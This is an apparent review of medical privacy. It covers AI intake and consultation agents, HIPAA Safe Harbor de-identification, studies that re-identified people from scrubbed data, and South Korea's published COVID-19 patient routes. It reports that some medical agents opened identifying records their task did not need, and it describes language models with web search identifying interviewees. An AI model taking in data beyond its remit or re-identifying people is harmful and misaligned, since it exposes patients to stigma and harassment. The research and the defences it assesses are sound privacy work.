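The trained agent's accuracy does not show that outside specialists can do without a patient's occupation, because the diagnoses come from real visits and Wang and colleagues added the jobs afterwards. Their appendix does not say that they matched the jobs to the diagnoses. An invented job in a bakery cannot explain a real patient's cough, so withholding it does not harm the diagnosis, and mentioning it might even mislead the specialist. The man who broke a bottle of carbon disulfide at a rayon mill had a real job, and the account of his work explained his illness.

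Using real jobs would help, but the scoring would still be flawed, because it counted whatever the department had recorded as correct, even if nobody had asked about work. If a doctor recorded solvent poisoning as an ordinary headache, an agent that recognised the poisoning would lose marks. *Clinical Work-Integrating Care in Current Practice*, a review of studies of medical specialists, found that the share who collected a patient's occupation ranged from 10% to 93%. The *SEOM-AEEMT consensus on occupational cancer and cancer-associated disability* describes a patient's occupational background as mandatory for suspecting and diagnosing occupational cancer.

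Other researchers have removed facts from medical cases to see how much worse a model's answers become. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed age, sex, race and occupation together. This made little difference on standard exam questions, but on a harder set it worsened the answers more than any other removal except that of the symptom history. The models tested are now old, and the effect could have come entirely from age and sex.

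In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one category of information at a time, including social history, from 469 cases. Removing laboratory results reduced accuracy most, by 19.8 percentage points, followed by imaging, symptoms and physical examination, so social history mattered less on average. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) suggests that models may also make little use of the background information they are given. In 1,053 cases, adding vital signs and earlier medical history to the patient's sex and main complaint improved diagnosis by only 0.2 points. These results are averages, however, and the loss can still be large for the few patients whose work made them ill.

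An agent could often send the medically useful details of a patient's job without the identifying ones. For a patient with a headache, "handles solvents at work" is more useful to a specialist than the name of a cleaning firm, and it applies to far more people. Wang and colleagues told their agent not to send job titles or employers but did not mention exposures, so it was free to send those instead. They do not report how often it did.

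If the agent says only that a patient's job is unavailable, the specialist should not assume that work is irrelevant. This matters because PrivMeSA turns specialists' advice into general lessons, stores them in the hospital and checks them before consulting again. Over 897 visits, the stored lessons reduced outside messages by 15% with no loss of accuracy. One lesson covers influenza in an adult "without specific occupational or environmental exposures". If that lesson came from a consultation in which the agent had declined to discuss the patient's work, it records an unknown exposure history as no exposure, and later patients' care could depend on it.

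### Other technical limits

*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing details that matter to care. The researchers added invented sensitive facts to published case reports and wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. For example, one patient lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. The researchers then checked how many of the invented facts nine models repeated in their answers.

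Telling the models to protect privacy worked better for some facts than for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 36.1% of quasi-identifiers without the instruction and 6.2% with it, but for social circumstances such as housing the figure fell only from 80.5% to 46.9%. Qwen 3.6 repeated about 70% of social circumstances either way. Adding a 100-word limit to the privacy instruction cut the share of GPT-5-nano's answers that revealed any invented fact from 54.6% to 14.8%, while quality fell from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

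These rates are approximate, because the automatic judge found leaks in 63.7% of a sample of answers, while human reviewers found them in 47.3%. The quality scores may also understate the harm from withholding facts. Guan and colleagues' example of a privacy-preserving answer recommends "proper medication storage" but does not mention that the patient has no refrigerator, which a nurse planning the patient's discharge would need to know. Since the reference answers were meant to balance privacy with usefulness, a vague answer could still score well.

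In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) trained a rewriting model to keep the facts a question needs and remove other sensitive details. On medical exam questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, their method reached 66.7% accuracy. PAPILLON reached 49.2%, below the 60.7% Llama reached without outside help. A hospital using PAPILLON could therefore send patient information outside and get worse answers than its local model would give alone. The personal details that Huang and colleagues added were medically irrelevant, as in the emergency-department experiment. Their rewriter also sometimes invented details, in one case stating that a sick child had a pet Chihuahua.

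A rewriting system could instead aim for a high k. Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, added this aim to PAPILLON, using a language model to estimate k from its general knowledge of populations. After they tuned the system on 166 chat queries, k scores barely changed, and leakage of names and other direct identifiers, which the tuning had not penalised, rose with four of the six local models. *CAMP* (2026) addresses the related problem of personal details that build up over several turns of a conversation before software sends them to an outside model.

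A hospital can also place a check outside the agent's control. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, found that some medical agents opened identifying records their task did not require, often without mentioning the contents in their answers. Stricter instructions reduced this, and a separate check before each record opened almost ended it in the model they tested. A similar check could cover outgoing messages. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the program that counted disclosures already had each patient's name, employer and address, so it could have blocked messages containing them. It would have missed paraphrases, and it would need extra rules for anything a patient mentioned only in conversation. As Lee and colleagues point out, HIPAA's rule that organisations use and share only the minimum necessary information does not apply to treatment, so such a check might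 be voluntary for a US hospital.

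## Three tests of identifying people after their names are removed

A US clinic can de-identify an intake transcript by removing everything on the Safe Harbor list or by asking an expert to judge the risk. Researchers have tried to identify people whose names had been removed from a survey of Californian homes, hospital notes from New York and a public set of interviews conducted by an AI. They identified some people in each test, but they started with very different information, so the percentages are hard to compare.

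### How Safe Harbor treats an intake interview

Safe Harbor's strictness about places goes back to 1997, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. She compared it with hospital data that had no names but did include birth dates, genders and ZIP codes (US postal codes), and mailed the state's governor his own medical records. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022), officials then proposed removing every place smaller than a state. After public comments, they allowed the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people share them.

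HHS guidance explains the full list of identifiers a clinic must remove, which covers the patient and also relatives, employers and household members. The clinic must remove the patient's street, town and county, the employer's name, and a father-in-law's name and phone number. It may keep the state, and it may keep an ordinary occupation because the list does not mention occupations. The record can also state that the father-in-law lives in the house and drives a bus. A country the patient visited may stay because the list covers only places smaller than a state, but the clinic must reduce the dates of the trip to the year.

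The nurse who visited Nigeria would still have her job, household and journey in the transcript, along with her state and her age, since Safe Harbor hides exact ages only above 89. Suppose the state has 8 million people, of whom one in 400 is a nurse, one in 20 lives in a household of five and one in 500 visited Nigeria that year. If these details are independent, about two other people match her:

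8,000,000 × 1/400 × 1/20 × 1/500 = 2

If one in 40 such people is her age, the expected number of other matches in the state falls to 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance that she is the only one.

Two other parts of the rule might protect her. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying characteristic, and HHS gives the example of a patient whose occupation appears as "current President of State University". The clinic must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the patient. A clinic would fail this condition if it knowingly left a patient's job as former president of the state university in the record.

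"Nurse" is much less distinctive than "university president", but the combination of details singles her out. HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and having read studies of re-identification does not count. A clinic that has never calculated k for the nurse's record therefore has no such knowledge. If it calculated k and concluded that the details identified her, it would have to remove more of them, so the rule gives clinics little reason to check.

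HHS applies the same list to free text. In one of its examples, intake notes contain the words "Newark, NJ" without any context. The clinic may leave the words in because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or a car accident. An AI intake transcript would rarely be so ambiguous, because the question "Where do you live?" would appear just above the answer.

### Expert determination

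Under the other method, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers what the expected recipient could learn by combining the data with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and no minimum k.

*Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) points out that an expert can be more or less strict than the list. For a study of imported malaria, an expert might keep "Nigeria" and the month of travel in the nurse's record but change "nurse" to "employed". For a study of infections among hospital staff, the expert might keep the job and change the country to "abroad". Some experts also put an end date on their approval, because new sources of outside information keep appearing.

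This method suits intake interviews better because it accounts for combinations of details, but most organisations follow the list instead. Krzyzanowski and Manson report that organisations seldom use the expert method, partly because its requirements are vague and partly because the expert bears so much responsibility.

### A survey of Californian homes

In 2006, researchers took air and dust samples from 50 homes in three California communities and interviewed a resident of each. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, describes an attempt about ten years later to identify those residents. HIPAA did not cover the original study, but its researchers wanted to know whether removing the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list would make the data safe to share. Two members of the team acted as attackers. The other four knew the participants' names, prepared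 the data and checked the attackers' answers.

The data included each participant's sex, ethnicity and education, when they had moved in, whether they owned the home and how many rooms it had. It contained no names, addresses or postal codes, and the four people who prepared it had also removed some details that Safe Harbor does not mention, such as the number of dogs. The attackers could still tell which community most records came from, partly because the original researchers had published the pollution levels for each area. The attackers compared the records with county property data, which cost $35 for one community, and with a commercial data broker's lists of residents.

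When the data included exact birth years, as Safe Harbor allows, the attackers correctly named 8 of the 32 participants from Atchison Village, a housing cooperative in Richmond. This is the study's often-repeated 25%, but those eight people are 16% of all 50 participants. When the data gave birth years only in ranges of ten or twenty years, the attackers correctly named one of the 32 and nobody in the other two communities. They also narrowed 4 of the 32 to fewer than five possible names.

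Even one in 32 is far above an earlier estimate that 0.04% of Americans are unique by year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code. That estimate left out housing, which Safe Harbor does not restrict. Housing details helped identify people when combined with age, sex, ethnicity and move-in date. They would not have been enough alone, because all 450 homes in Atchison Village date from 1942 and 40% have the same layout.

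The attackers also depended on local records. Most participants in Atchison Village owned their homes, and the county's data listed them by name with each home's layout. Liberty Village, also in Richmond, was a rental complex that the county recorded as a single block, so the attackers built their own list from satellite images and rental websites. An AI intake system that takes an exposure history might ask when the patient's house was built and how it is heated. How much the answers reveal would depend on what the county publishes.

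News stories, like property records, can be used to identify patients. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues compared news stories with statewide hospital data. In Maine, 28.3% of the people named in the stories matched exactly one hospital stay, and in Vermont 34% did. Redacting the data to the Safe Harbor standard prevented most of these matches, lowering the rates to 3.2% and 10.6%. The risk to an ordinary patient is lower because these rates cover only people whose misfortunes were reported in the news.

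Deven McGraw, a privacy official at HHS, defended the rule against Sweeney's criticisms on similar grounds, arguing in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that de-identification was never meant to reduce the risk to zero. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single re-identification as proof of failure, but it does not settle whether 3%, 10% or 25% is too high.

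### Residence histories

The Californian data described one home per person, but medical records often show every address a patient has had, which is much more distinctive. In *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011) used health-insurance records of 928,708 people in Montreal, about a quarter of the population, to estimate how many residents were unique by postal code alone. Almost nobody was unique with one year of postal codes, but 17.4% were with two years, 35% with five years, and about 43% with eleven years.

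The jump occurs because a second year of data greatly increases the number of possible combinations. The data contained 3,530 postal codes, so there are 3,530 × 3,530, or about 12.5 million, possible pairs of codes for two years. Neighbours who stay put share a pair, but someone who moves between two ordinary streets may be the only person in the city to have made that move. About 48% of residents kept the same address for all eleven years, which suggests that most of those who moved became unique.

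Safe Harbor would remove the full postal codes but leave a list of the states where a patient had lived. It would also leave a list of past occupations, which Yu advises clinicians to collect in full. El Emam and colleagues did not study jobs, but the same reasoning applies to job histories, because any large state has many nurses but very few who used to be bakers and then bus drivers.

### Predicting facts from New York hospital notes

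A spreadsheet of homes has fixed columns, but free text can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with Philter, a program that many researchers use for this, then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and insurance type, whether their area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

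The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on all six facts. For the borough, Jiang and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), averaged over the boroughs. The AUC for Brooklyn, for example, is the chance that the model gives a higher Brooklyn score to a randomly chosen patient who lives there than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

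| Text given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57% |
| Note after scrubbing | 78.35% |
| Full note | 82.78% |

A diagnosis reveals a little about where someone lives, because illnesses are more common in some areas than others. The rest of the note reveals much more. The researchers give the invented example of a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage", from which a reader can infer her sex and might guess that she lives somewhere wealthy. Since scrubbing reduced the AUC by only 4.43 points, they conclude that most of the risk comes from text that Safe Harbor treats as harmless.

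That conclusion may be too strong. An address shows which borough a patient lives in, so if the full notes had usually included one, a good model should have scored close to 100%. Either most notes had no address to remove or the model used the addresses poorly. Philter may also have missed some identifiers, such as the name of a clinic in a particular borough, and the model could have learned from those. An AUC of 78.35% also does not mean that the model predicted the right borough 78% of the time.

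### From six predictions to one patient

Knowing someone's borough is a long way from knowing their name. To get from one to the other, Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a list of all the patients, including the six facts about each. The attacker finds everyone on the list who fits the model's predictions and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is the chance that the right patient is in the group, divided by the size of the group. If the group included the right patient 10% of the time and had 29 members, to take an invented case, the chance would be:

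0.10 × 1/29 ≈ 0.34%

The best result in the real experiment was the same figure, 0.34%, which the researchers found by trying every setting for how many predictions to accept for each fact. An attacker who always guessed the most common answers succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the model did about 37 times better.

It is a large assumption that someone trying to identify patients would have the complete patient list. Anyone who had it would already know who the hospital's patients were, how they were insured and when they had been seen. A hospital employee might have such a list, or a criminal after a data breach, but most outsiders would not, as in the emergency-department experiment. Jiang and colleagues mention voter lists as another source, but a voter list gives dates of birth, not dates of hospital notes. The model did not predict dates of birth, and the researchers used the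 date of the note as a stand-in.

A longer list also makes each match less likely to be correct. Simon and colleagues imagine an insurer that covers one in five residents of a state. If three of its members share a set of details, about 15 residents of the state will share them, and the chance of picking the right person falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 15. By the same reasoning, if only a fifth of the people on the New York attacker's list were patients, the 0.34% would fall to about 0.07%.

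Other assumptions lower the estimate. The model was small and of a type dating from 2018, and the attacker chose at random within each group. A determined person could look up the candidates on social media and rule some out. Jiang and colleagues therefore regard 0.34% as a low estimate.

### Whether 0.34% is small

A risk of 0.34% is about one patient in 294. Someone trying to find a particular patient would almost certainly fail, but a hospital that releases a large collection of notes could make many people identifiable. Jiang and colleagues calculate that about 170 patients would be identifiable in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database. They also estimate that more than 800,000 people would be identifiable across urban America, but only if hospitals released everyone's notes and an attacker had a matching list for each hospital.

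An attacker who named every patient would make about 293 wrong matches for each correct one, and the method offers little help in telling them apart. That limits its value for blackmail or fraud, but Sweeney and colleagues observe that a person can suffer from a match that others believe, whether or not it is right. An employer who wrongly thought a record of drug treatment belonged to a job applicant might reject the applicant because of it.

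The average also hides differences between patients. Someone with a common complaint in a populous borough may face almost no risk, while someone with a rare disease and an unusual job may face a risk far above 0.34%. Simon and colleagues focused on the highest risk to any individual when they prepared data on suicide attempts for release. That seems the better measure for intake interviews, because patients with unusual lives have the most revealing social histories.

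### Identifiers that scrubbing programs miss

All this assumes that the clinic has removed what the list requires. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested several programs on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, where annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two programs built to find identifiers caught 75.9% and 80.1% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, caught 96.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the program that scored 75.9%, because it normally receives each patient's real details to search for and did not have them in this test.

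Sonnet still missed 211 identifiers in one run, including 61 local terms such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. After the researchers described such terms in the model's instructions, misses of these terms fell to 13. They based the new instructions on errors in the same notes, so the improvement might be smaller at a different hospital.

The human annotators had overlooked local terms too. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who examined 49 of them agreed that all 49 were identifiers. A clinic that has its staff check the software's work, as the Boston hospital did with AMIE's transcripts, may miss the same identifiers the software misses, because familiar abbreviations are easy to overlook.

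Programs can also fail on a new kind of text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while programs with dictionaries of names found 97%. Intake chats would be another new kind of text, in which a patient might misspell the name of a town, call an employer "the mill by the river" or mention a daughter by her nickname. A clinic would need to test its software on its own chats before relying on it.

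### Scientists in a public set of interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI interviewer, about how people use AI at work. The company had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned at least one publication. Using language models that could search the web, Li linked 6 of the 24 to specific works. Some of these works were theses, which have a single author. A link to a paper with several authors narrows the search to a handful of people.

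Six out of 24 is 25%, the same rate as for Atchison Village, and it has the same weakness. The six are 4.8% of all 125 scientists. Li compared each interview with the publication by hand and found that they agreed on methods, results and timing, but had no list of true identities to confirm the matches. The work required little skill, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

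This test is the closest of the three to an intake interview because an AI asked the questions. The AI first asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. In several cases no single answer identified the scientist, but the AI's follow-up questions drew out the remaining identifying details. An AI intake system that asks a patient to describe a normal working day, and then asks about each part of it, could unintentionally collect enough detail to identify the patient in the same way.

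Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down and seek consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By early January 2026 it had clarified the description of the data but left the interviews online.

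The advice to leave out identifying information was harder to follow than it sounds. A scientist could easily leave out their name and university, but might not realise that their thesis topic could identify them just as well. The interviewer also told participants in another part of the study that it would not personally attribute their answers to them. Patients told to "avoid identifying details" during a clinic's intake chat would find the advice even harder to follow, because the doctor needs many of those details.

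### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li (2026) report in *AGENTDOXX* that another team identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same interviews. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated searches. They had no way to confirm those people's identities either.

To get round this problem, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people whose names they knew. The people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about their lives. A language model used those pages to write an interview for each person, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Volunteers did no better than chance at telling the artificial interviews from genuine ones.

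The five best setups correctly identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Three models without web access still identified between 15% and 28%, using what they had learned in training. Blocking web access would therefore prevent some identifications but not all.

Most patients would be harder to find than the people in AgentDoxx, who had all chosen to appear in public. More than half were journalists, film-makers, chief executives, professors or actors. Even within this group, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors on average, but only 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are all online and point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Wen and Li warn that their figures are not an estimate for the general population. A web search may fail to identify a nurse with no public profile but still identify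 a patient who owns a small business with a website.

The models' confidence ratings are more worrying, because an attacker could use them to discard doubtful names and keep a shorter list that was nearly all correct. Across six set-ups, about 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with about 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. The attacker in the New York experiment could not tell the one correct match from 293 wrong ones.

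Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 set-ups.

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
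| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After the standard masking, at least one model could still name 85.3% of the people. That figure would be lower for interviews in general, because the researchers had picked interviews in which models could identify the person. But it shows why masking is a weak defence when an ordinary description of someone's work can identify them.

The stronger defences also have drawbacks. Deleting identifying passages may remove the exposure that explains an illness. False details would be worse in medical research, because changing the nurse's destination to Norway would leave her malaria unexplained. An attacker would leave out the instruction. Even when models received it, their searches had already found the name in 37% of the cases where they withheld it.

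### What each attacker had to know

| Data | What the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Californian homes | Local property records and lists of residents | 8 of 32 people named in one community |
| New York hospital notes | Notes with known answers for training, and a complete patient list | At best 0.34% of patients picked correctly |
| Interviews with scientists | A language model with web search | 6 of 24 interviews linked to publications |
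| AgentDoxx | A language model with web search | 47% to 48% of 822 people with public profiles named |

The New York attacker needed the most privileged information and had the least success, partly because the six facts were general. Many people share the same sex, borough and type of insurance, but a thesis topic may identify one person. The attackers with web search did not need a list. HHS explains that linking a record to a name takes distinctive details, a source that includes names and a way to match the two. For people whose work is online, a search engine now provides the source and a language model does the matching.

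None of these attackers knew the people they were looking for. El Emam and colleagues point out that if a person is unique in the population, someone who knows their details can recognise their record with certainty, even without knowing beforehand that it is in the data. The nurse's coworkers therefore threaten her privacy more than any of these attackers would, and Safe Harbor doesn't remove any of the details they would need.

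European law uses a different test, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Besides removing the listed identifiers, a clinic in the United States can require recipients to sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone, which HHS allows but does not mandate. The clinic can also share less data. For example, researchers who study imported malaria may need to know only that a patient visited a malarial country in the past year, and the clinic could share that fact without the conversation.

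## South Korea's publication of COVID-19 patients' movements

In early 2020, South Korean local governments published notices about people with COVID-19, giving each patient a number instead of a name. A notice usually included the patient's sex, age and neighbourhood, how they had caught the virus, and where they had been in the previous few days, often to the minute. Officials wanted strangers who had been in the same places to get tested. But neighbours, colleagues and relatives also read the notices, and they could identify a patient from a few of these details.

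### How officials gathered the details

After a patient tested positive, an investigator phoned to ask where they had been, whom they had met and whether they had followed the infection rules (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Causing trouble and being transmissible*). Investigators sometimes also reviewed security-camera footage and card records. *In defence of digital contact-tracing*, an academic paper supporting the system, presents phone locations and card records as a fallback for when interviews were not enough.

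South Korea's *Infectious Diseases Control and Prevention Act*, as amended in March 2020, required patients to answer investigators' questions. Anyone who lied, deliberately left something out or refused to cooperate without good cause faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. Health officials could demand a patient's address, medical records and immigration records from other organisations, and could obtain phone locations through the police. Organisations that received this information could use it only for infectious-disease work and then had to destroy it.

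Under the Act, patients also risked a fine of up to 10 million won if, during an alert, they lied to medical staff about facts needed to determine whether they were infected. The Act also required medical staff to check travel information from the health ministry when they treated someone. With a similar rule in Dallas, the physician might have learned of Duncan's journey from Liberia without relying on the nurse to mention it.

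### The case for publishing

The same Act required the health minister to promptly publish patients' movements, means of transport, contacts and places of treatment once an alert reached a set level. Parliament added this duty in July 2015, the year of an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Civil society groups trace the policy to criticism that the government had responded too slowly to MERS, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *In South Korea, pandemic data transparency comes at a high cost*.

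Officials had a good reason to publish where patients had been and when. An investigator can phone a patient's family and colleagues, but the patient cannot name the stranger at the next table in a restaurant. A public notice can reach that stranger without the government needing to know who else was eating there.

This reasoning does not justify publishing everything else about the patient. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Too Much Information* that officials have already found the patient, so the patient's age, employer and relatives do little to help them find anyone else.

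### What 970 notices revealed

Jung and colleagues collected the notices of 970 patients in seven large cities, covering 20 January to 20 April 2020. They scored homes and workplaces by the most precise location given: 0 for no location, 1 for a large city district, 2 for a neighbourhood, 3 for a street and 4 for an exact building. Relationships scored 1 if the notice revealed only the relationship and 2 if it also gave a place. Routine behaviour scored 1 if the patient repeatedly visited the same place at a particular time.

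The researchers also counted locations that a reader could work out. Suppose a notice says that a patient walked home from a named shop in five minutes. At the researchers' assumed speed of 3 km an hour, the home is within 0.25 km of the shop, inside a circle of:

π × 0.25² ≈ 0.2 square kilometres

An average neighbourhood in these cities covers 3.9 square kilometres, so knowing the walking time reduces the area to search to about a twentieth of that. Jung and colleagues gave a five-minute walk like this a score of 3, the same as a published street.

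| What a reader could learn | Patients | Share of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 970 | 100% |
| Exact age or year of birth | 839 | 86.5% |
| Home, to the neighbourhood or closer | 759 | 78.2% |
| A relationship with another person | 472 | 48.7% |
| A regular routine | 234 | 24.1% |
| Workplace, to the street or closer | 216 | 22.3% |
| Religion | 111 | 11.4% |

Many of the patients whose workplaces were not revealed probably had no job, so the figure for workplaces is less reassuring than it may look. When the virus spread through a workplace, officials often named the building, and in an outbreak at a Seoul call centre they also gave the floor.

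One notice describes a 50-year-old woman who had been in contact with an infected pastor of her church. On three mornings in a row, she left home at 7.05 and walked to the same subway station. On two of those afternoons, she went to the same two shops soon after three o'clock. A neighbour could have recognised her from fewer details than these. Officials already had national guidance to list places where a patient had been in contact with others, but this notice listed both shops even though it stated that she had no direct contact with anyone there.

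Nationality could narrow the possibilities even further. The notices gave the nationality of every foreign patient, and only one patient came from Gambia. About 260 Gambians lived in South Korea at the time. If half of them were the patient's sex and one in 30 of those was the same age, about four people would match:

260 × 1/2 × 1/30 ≈ 4

Adding a neighbourhood would probably leave only one.

Jung and colleagues measured how much the notices revealed but did not test how many patients a reader could identify from them. However, they guessed one man's job from his repeated trips to a church, and a news article confirmed that he was a missionary.

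### Blame and false rumours

Human Rights Watch reported that the published details allowed people to identify patients, which led to harassment and the malicious posting of private information online. In Suwon, a man's movements overlapped with those of his sister-in-law, and people on social media and in the press accused them of having an affair. Jung and colleagues report that the rumour was false. People had inferred it from notices that correctly showed the two in the same places.

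Asia Economy's *More Afraid of People's Gaze Than Being Sick* quotes online comments from other readers who called patients selfish for going out with symptoms and demanded their real names.

Patients feared this kind of reaction more than some medical risks. In June 2020, researchers surveyed 110 patients in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. On a five-point scale, patients rated their fear of blame and harm from others at 3.87, compared with 3.46 for catching the virus again and 2.75 for never fully recovering (Bahk, 2020, *Social stigma poses threat to coronavirus survivors*). When asked what the authorities should improve, they gave their highest rating to protecting patients' human rights (Choi, *COVID-19 Confirmed Patient*).

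Kang, Kim and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had recovered from COVID-19. Forty-five felt that others looked down on people who had caught the virus, and 37 of them had been treated badly, with experiences ranging from rumours to losing a job. Some said they had delayed getting tested because they feared stigma.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the notices. Lim's *'Corona Stigma' Causing Social Discrimination and Disadvantages Against Confirmed Cases* reports a repeated national survey in which the share of adults who feared being blamed if they caught the virus was 68.3% in March 2020, 57.1% in May and 67.8% in late October. By then, national guidelines no longer allowed officials to publish ages or individual routes. Of the 52 people interviewed, 32 caught the virus in 2021, after this change. People would therefore have feared blame even without detailed notices. But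 the interviewees said others judged patients by whether they had visited several places while ill, and a published route made that easy to check.

### The Itaewon outbreak

Nightclubs in Seoul reopened on 30 April 2020, at the start of a holiday. From 6 May, officials found infections among visitors to clubs in the Itaewon district, and the media reported that some of the clubs were gay clubs. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2020), most of them Seoul city officials, describe the response in *Coronavirus Disease Exposure and Spread from Nightclubs, South Korea*. Gay men in South Korea often hide their sexuality because of discrimination, so officials worried that clubgoers would avoid testing. A coworker who saw a club in a patient's published route might assume, rightly or wrongly, that the patient was gay.

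The city consulted groups representing sexual minorities, who recommended anonymous testing. Clinics then asked people only for a phone number. On 13 May, the national disease-control agency changed its guidelines so that it would list the clubs on its website and local governments would omit them from individual patients' routes (KCDC, press release of 14 May 2020). People who had been to a club could still learn of the risk, but neighbours could no longer find the club in a patient's published route.

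*Seoul sees virus tests surge after promising anonymity* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reported that testing rose sharply after the promise of anonymity. It is unclear how much the promise contributed, because officials were also texting tens of thousands of people to urge them to get tested. By 25 May, clinics had done 41,612 tests linked to the outbreak. Only 1,627 were anonymous, and one of those was positive. The promise may also have reassured people who then gave their names. The anonymous tests were not fully anonymous, since officials contacted anyone who tested positive to ask for personal details.

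Officials used phone locations, card records and the clubs' visitor lists to find 5,517 people to screen. They also texted 57,536 people whose phones had been near the clubs for more than half an hour. This let them reach many strangers without publishing anyone's route, but it required searching the phone records of everybody nearby. A public list of venues would have been less intrusive for a person who wanted to keep a visit to a gay club private, provided that people read it and came forward.

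The outbreak also shows why officials were unwilling to withhold the clubs' names. Of the 246 people whose infections were linked to the outbreak by 25 May, 150 had caught the virus from an earlier case rather than at a club.

### Later limits on the notices

At first, local governments published some sensitive details without strict guidelines, according to *Running the COVID-19 marathon* (2020), a study of behaviour in Seoul. On 9 March, the head of the National Human Rights Commission accepted that some disclosure was necessary but criticised its extent. She suggested listing places and times without linking them to individual patients, Jeong reported in *Human Rights Commissioner*.

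The first national guidelines, issued on 14 March, kept each patient's route but told officials to leave out exact home and workplace addresses. They allowed an exception for workplaces where the virus might have spread to the public. In April, the agency limited publication to 14 days after a patient's last contact with others.

Jung and colleagues compared notices from before and after the March guidelines. The average workplace score fell from 1.50 to 0.44, and changes in who was catching the virus and where may partly explain the fall. The score for homes barely changed, from 1.95 to 1.98, unsurprisingly, because the guidelines still allowed officials to name a patient's neighbourhood. The share of notices that revealed a religion also fell, from 19% to 5%, but by then most religious services had moved online.

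In October, the authorities adopted something close to the commission's proposal. Jo reports in *Health Authorities Issue Guidelines* that local governments could no longer publish a patient's sex, age, nationality or workplace name, or a home location more precise than the neighbourhood. They were to list places with the times of exposure, but not name any place where they had identified every contact. The authorities still defended naming other places, down to the floor of a building or the carriage of a train, because withholding them could put many people at risk. This is a reasonable defence of the October notices, but it does not explain why earlier notices gave a patient's age and relatives.

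Some local governments continued to publish individual patients' routes, according to Human Rights Watch. Jung and colleagues found that copies of some deleted notices remained on news sites, blogs and social media.

### Whether publication reduced infections

In *Everyone knows what you did*, Yoon studied 4,237 published visits by COVID-19 patients to places in Seoul between January and October 2020. Yoon compared the city's 25 districts week by week, using phone signals to estimate foot traffic and card payments to measure spending. For each extra published visit per 1,000 residents, foot traffic fell by about 16% the following week and spending by about 55%. Neither fell significantly in the second week.

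The effects in the average district would be much smaller than these figures, because it had only 0.01 published visits per 1,000 residents in a week. At that rate, foot traffic would fall by about 0.2% and spending by about 0.6%. Even at the highest rate in the data, 0.23, foot traffic would fall by about 4% and spending by about 12%. A restaurant named in a notice could lose far more than its district did, but Yoon did not measure losses at individual businesses.

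New infections did not change significantly after publication, which could mean that the notices prevented the virus from spreading or that they had no effect. Yoon favors the first explanation, since an infected visitor would otherwise have put a district at risk. The comparison could also miss a benefit, because people throughout Seoul, including those in districts with no published visits, could read the notices and change their plans. South Korea was testing widely, isolating patients and requiring masks in the same period, so the effect of publication alone remains uncertain.

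### What carries over to AI intake

A single conversation with an AI intake system could record most of the quasi-identifiers in the Korean notices. A neighbour who read the transcript could identify the patient as easily as from a public notice.

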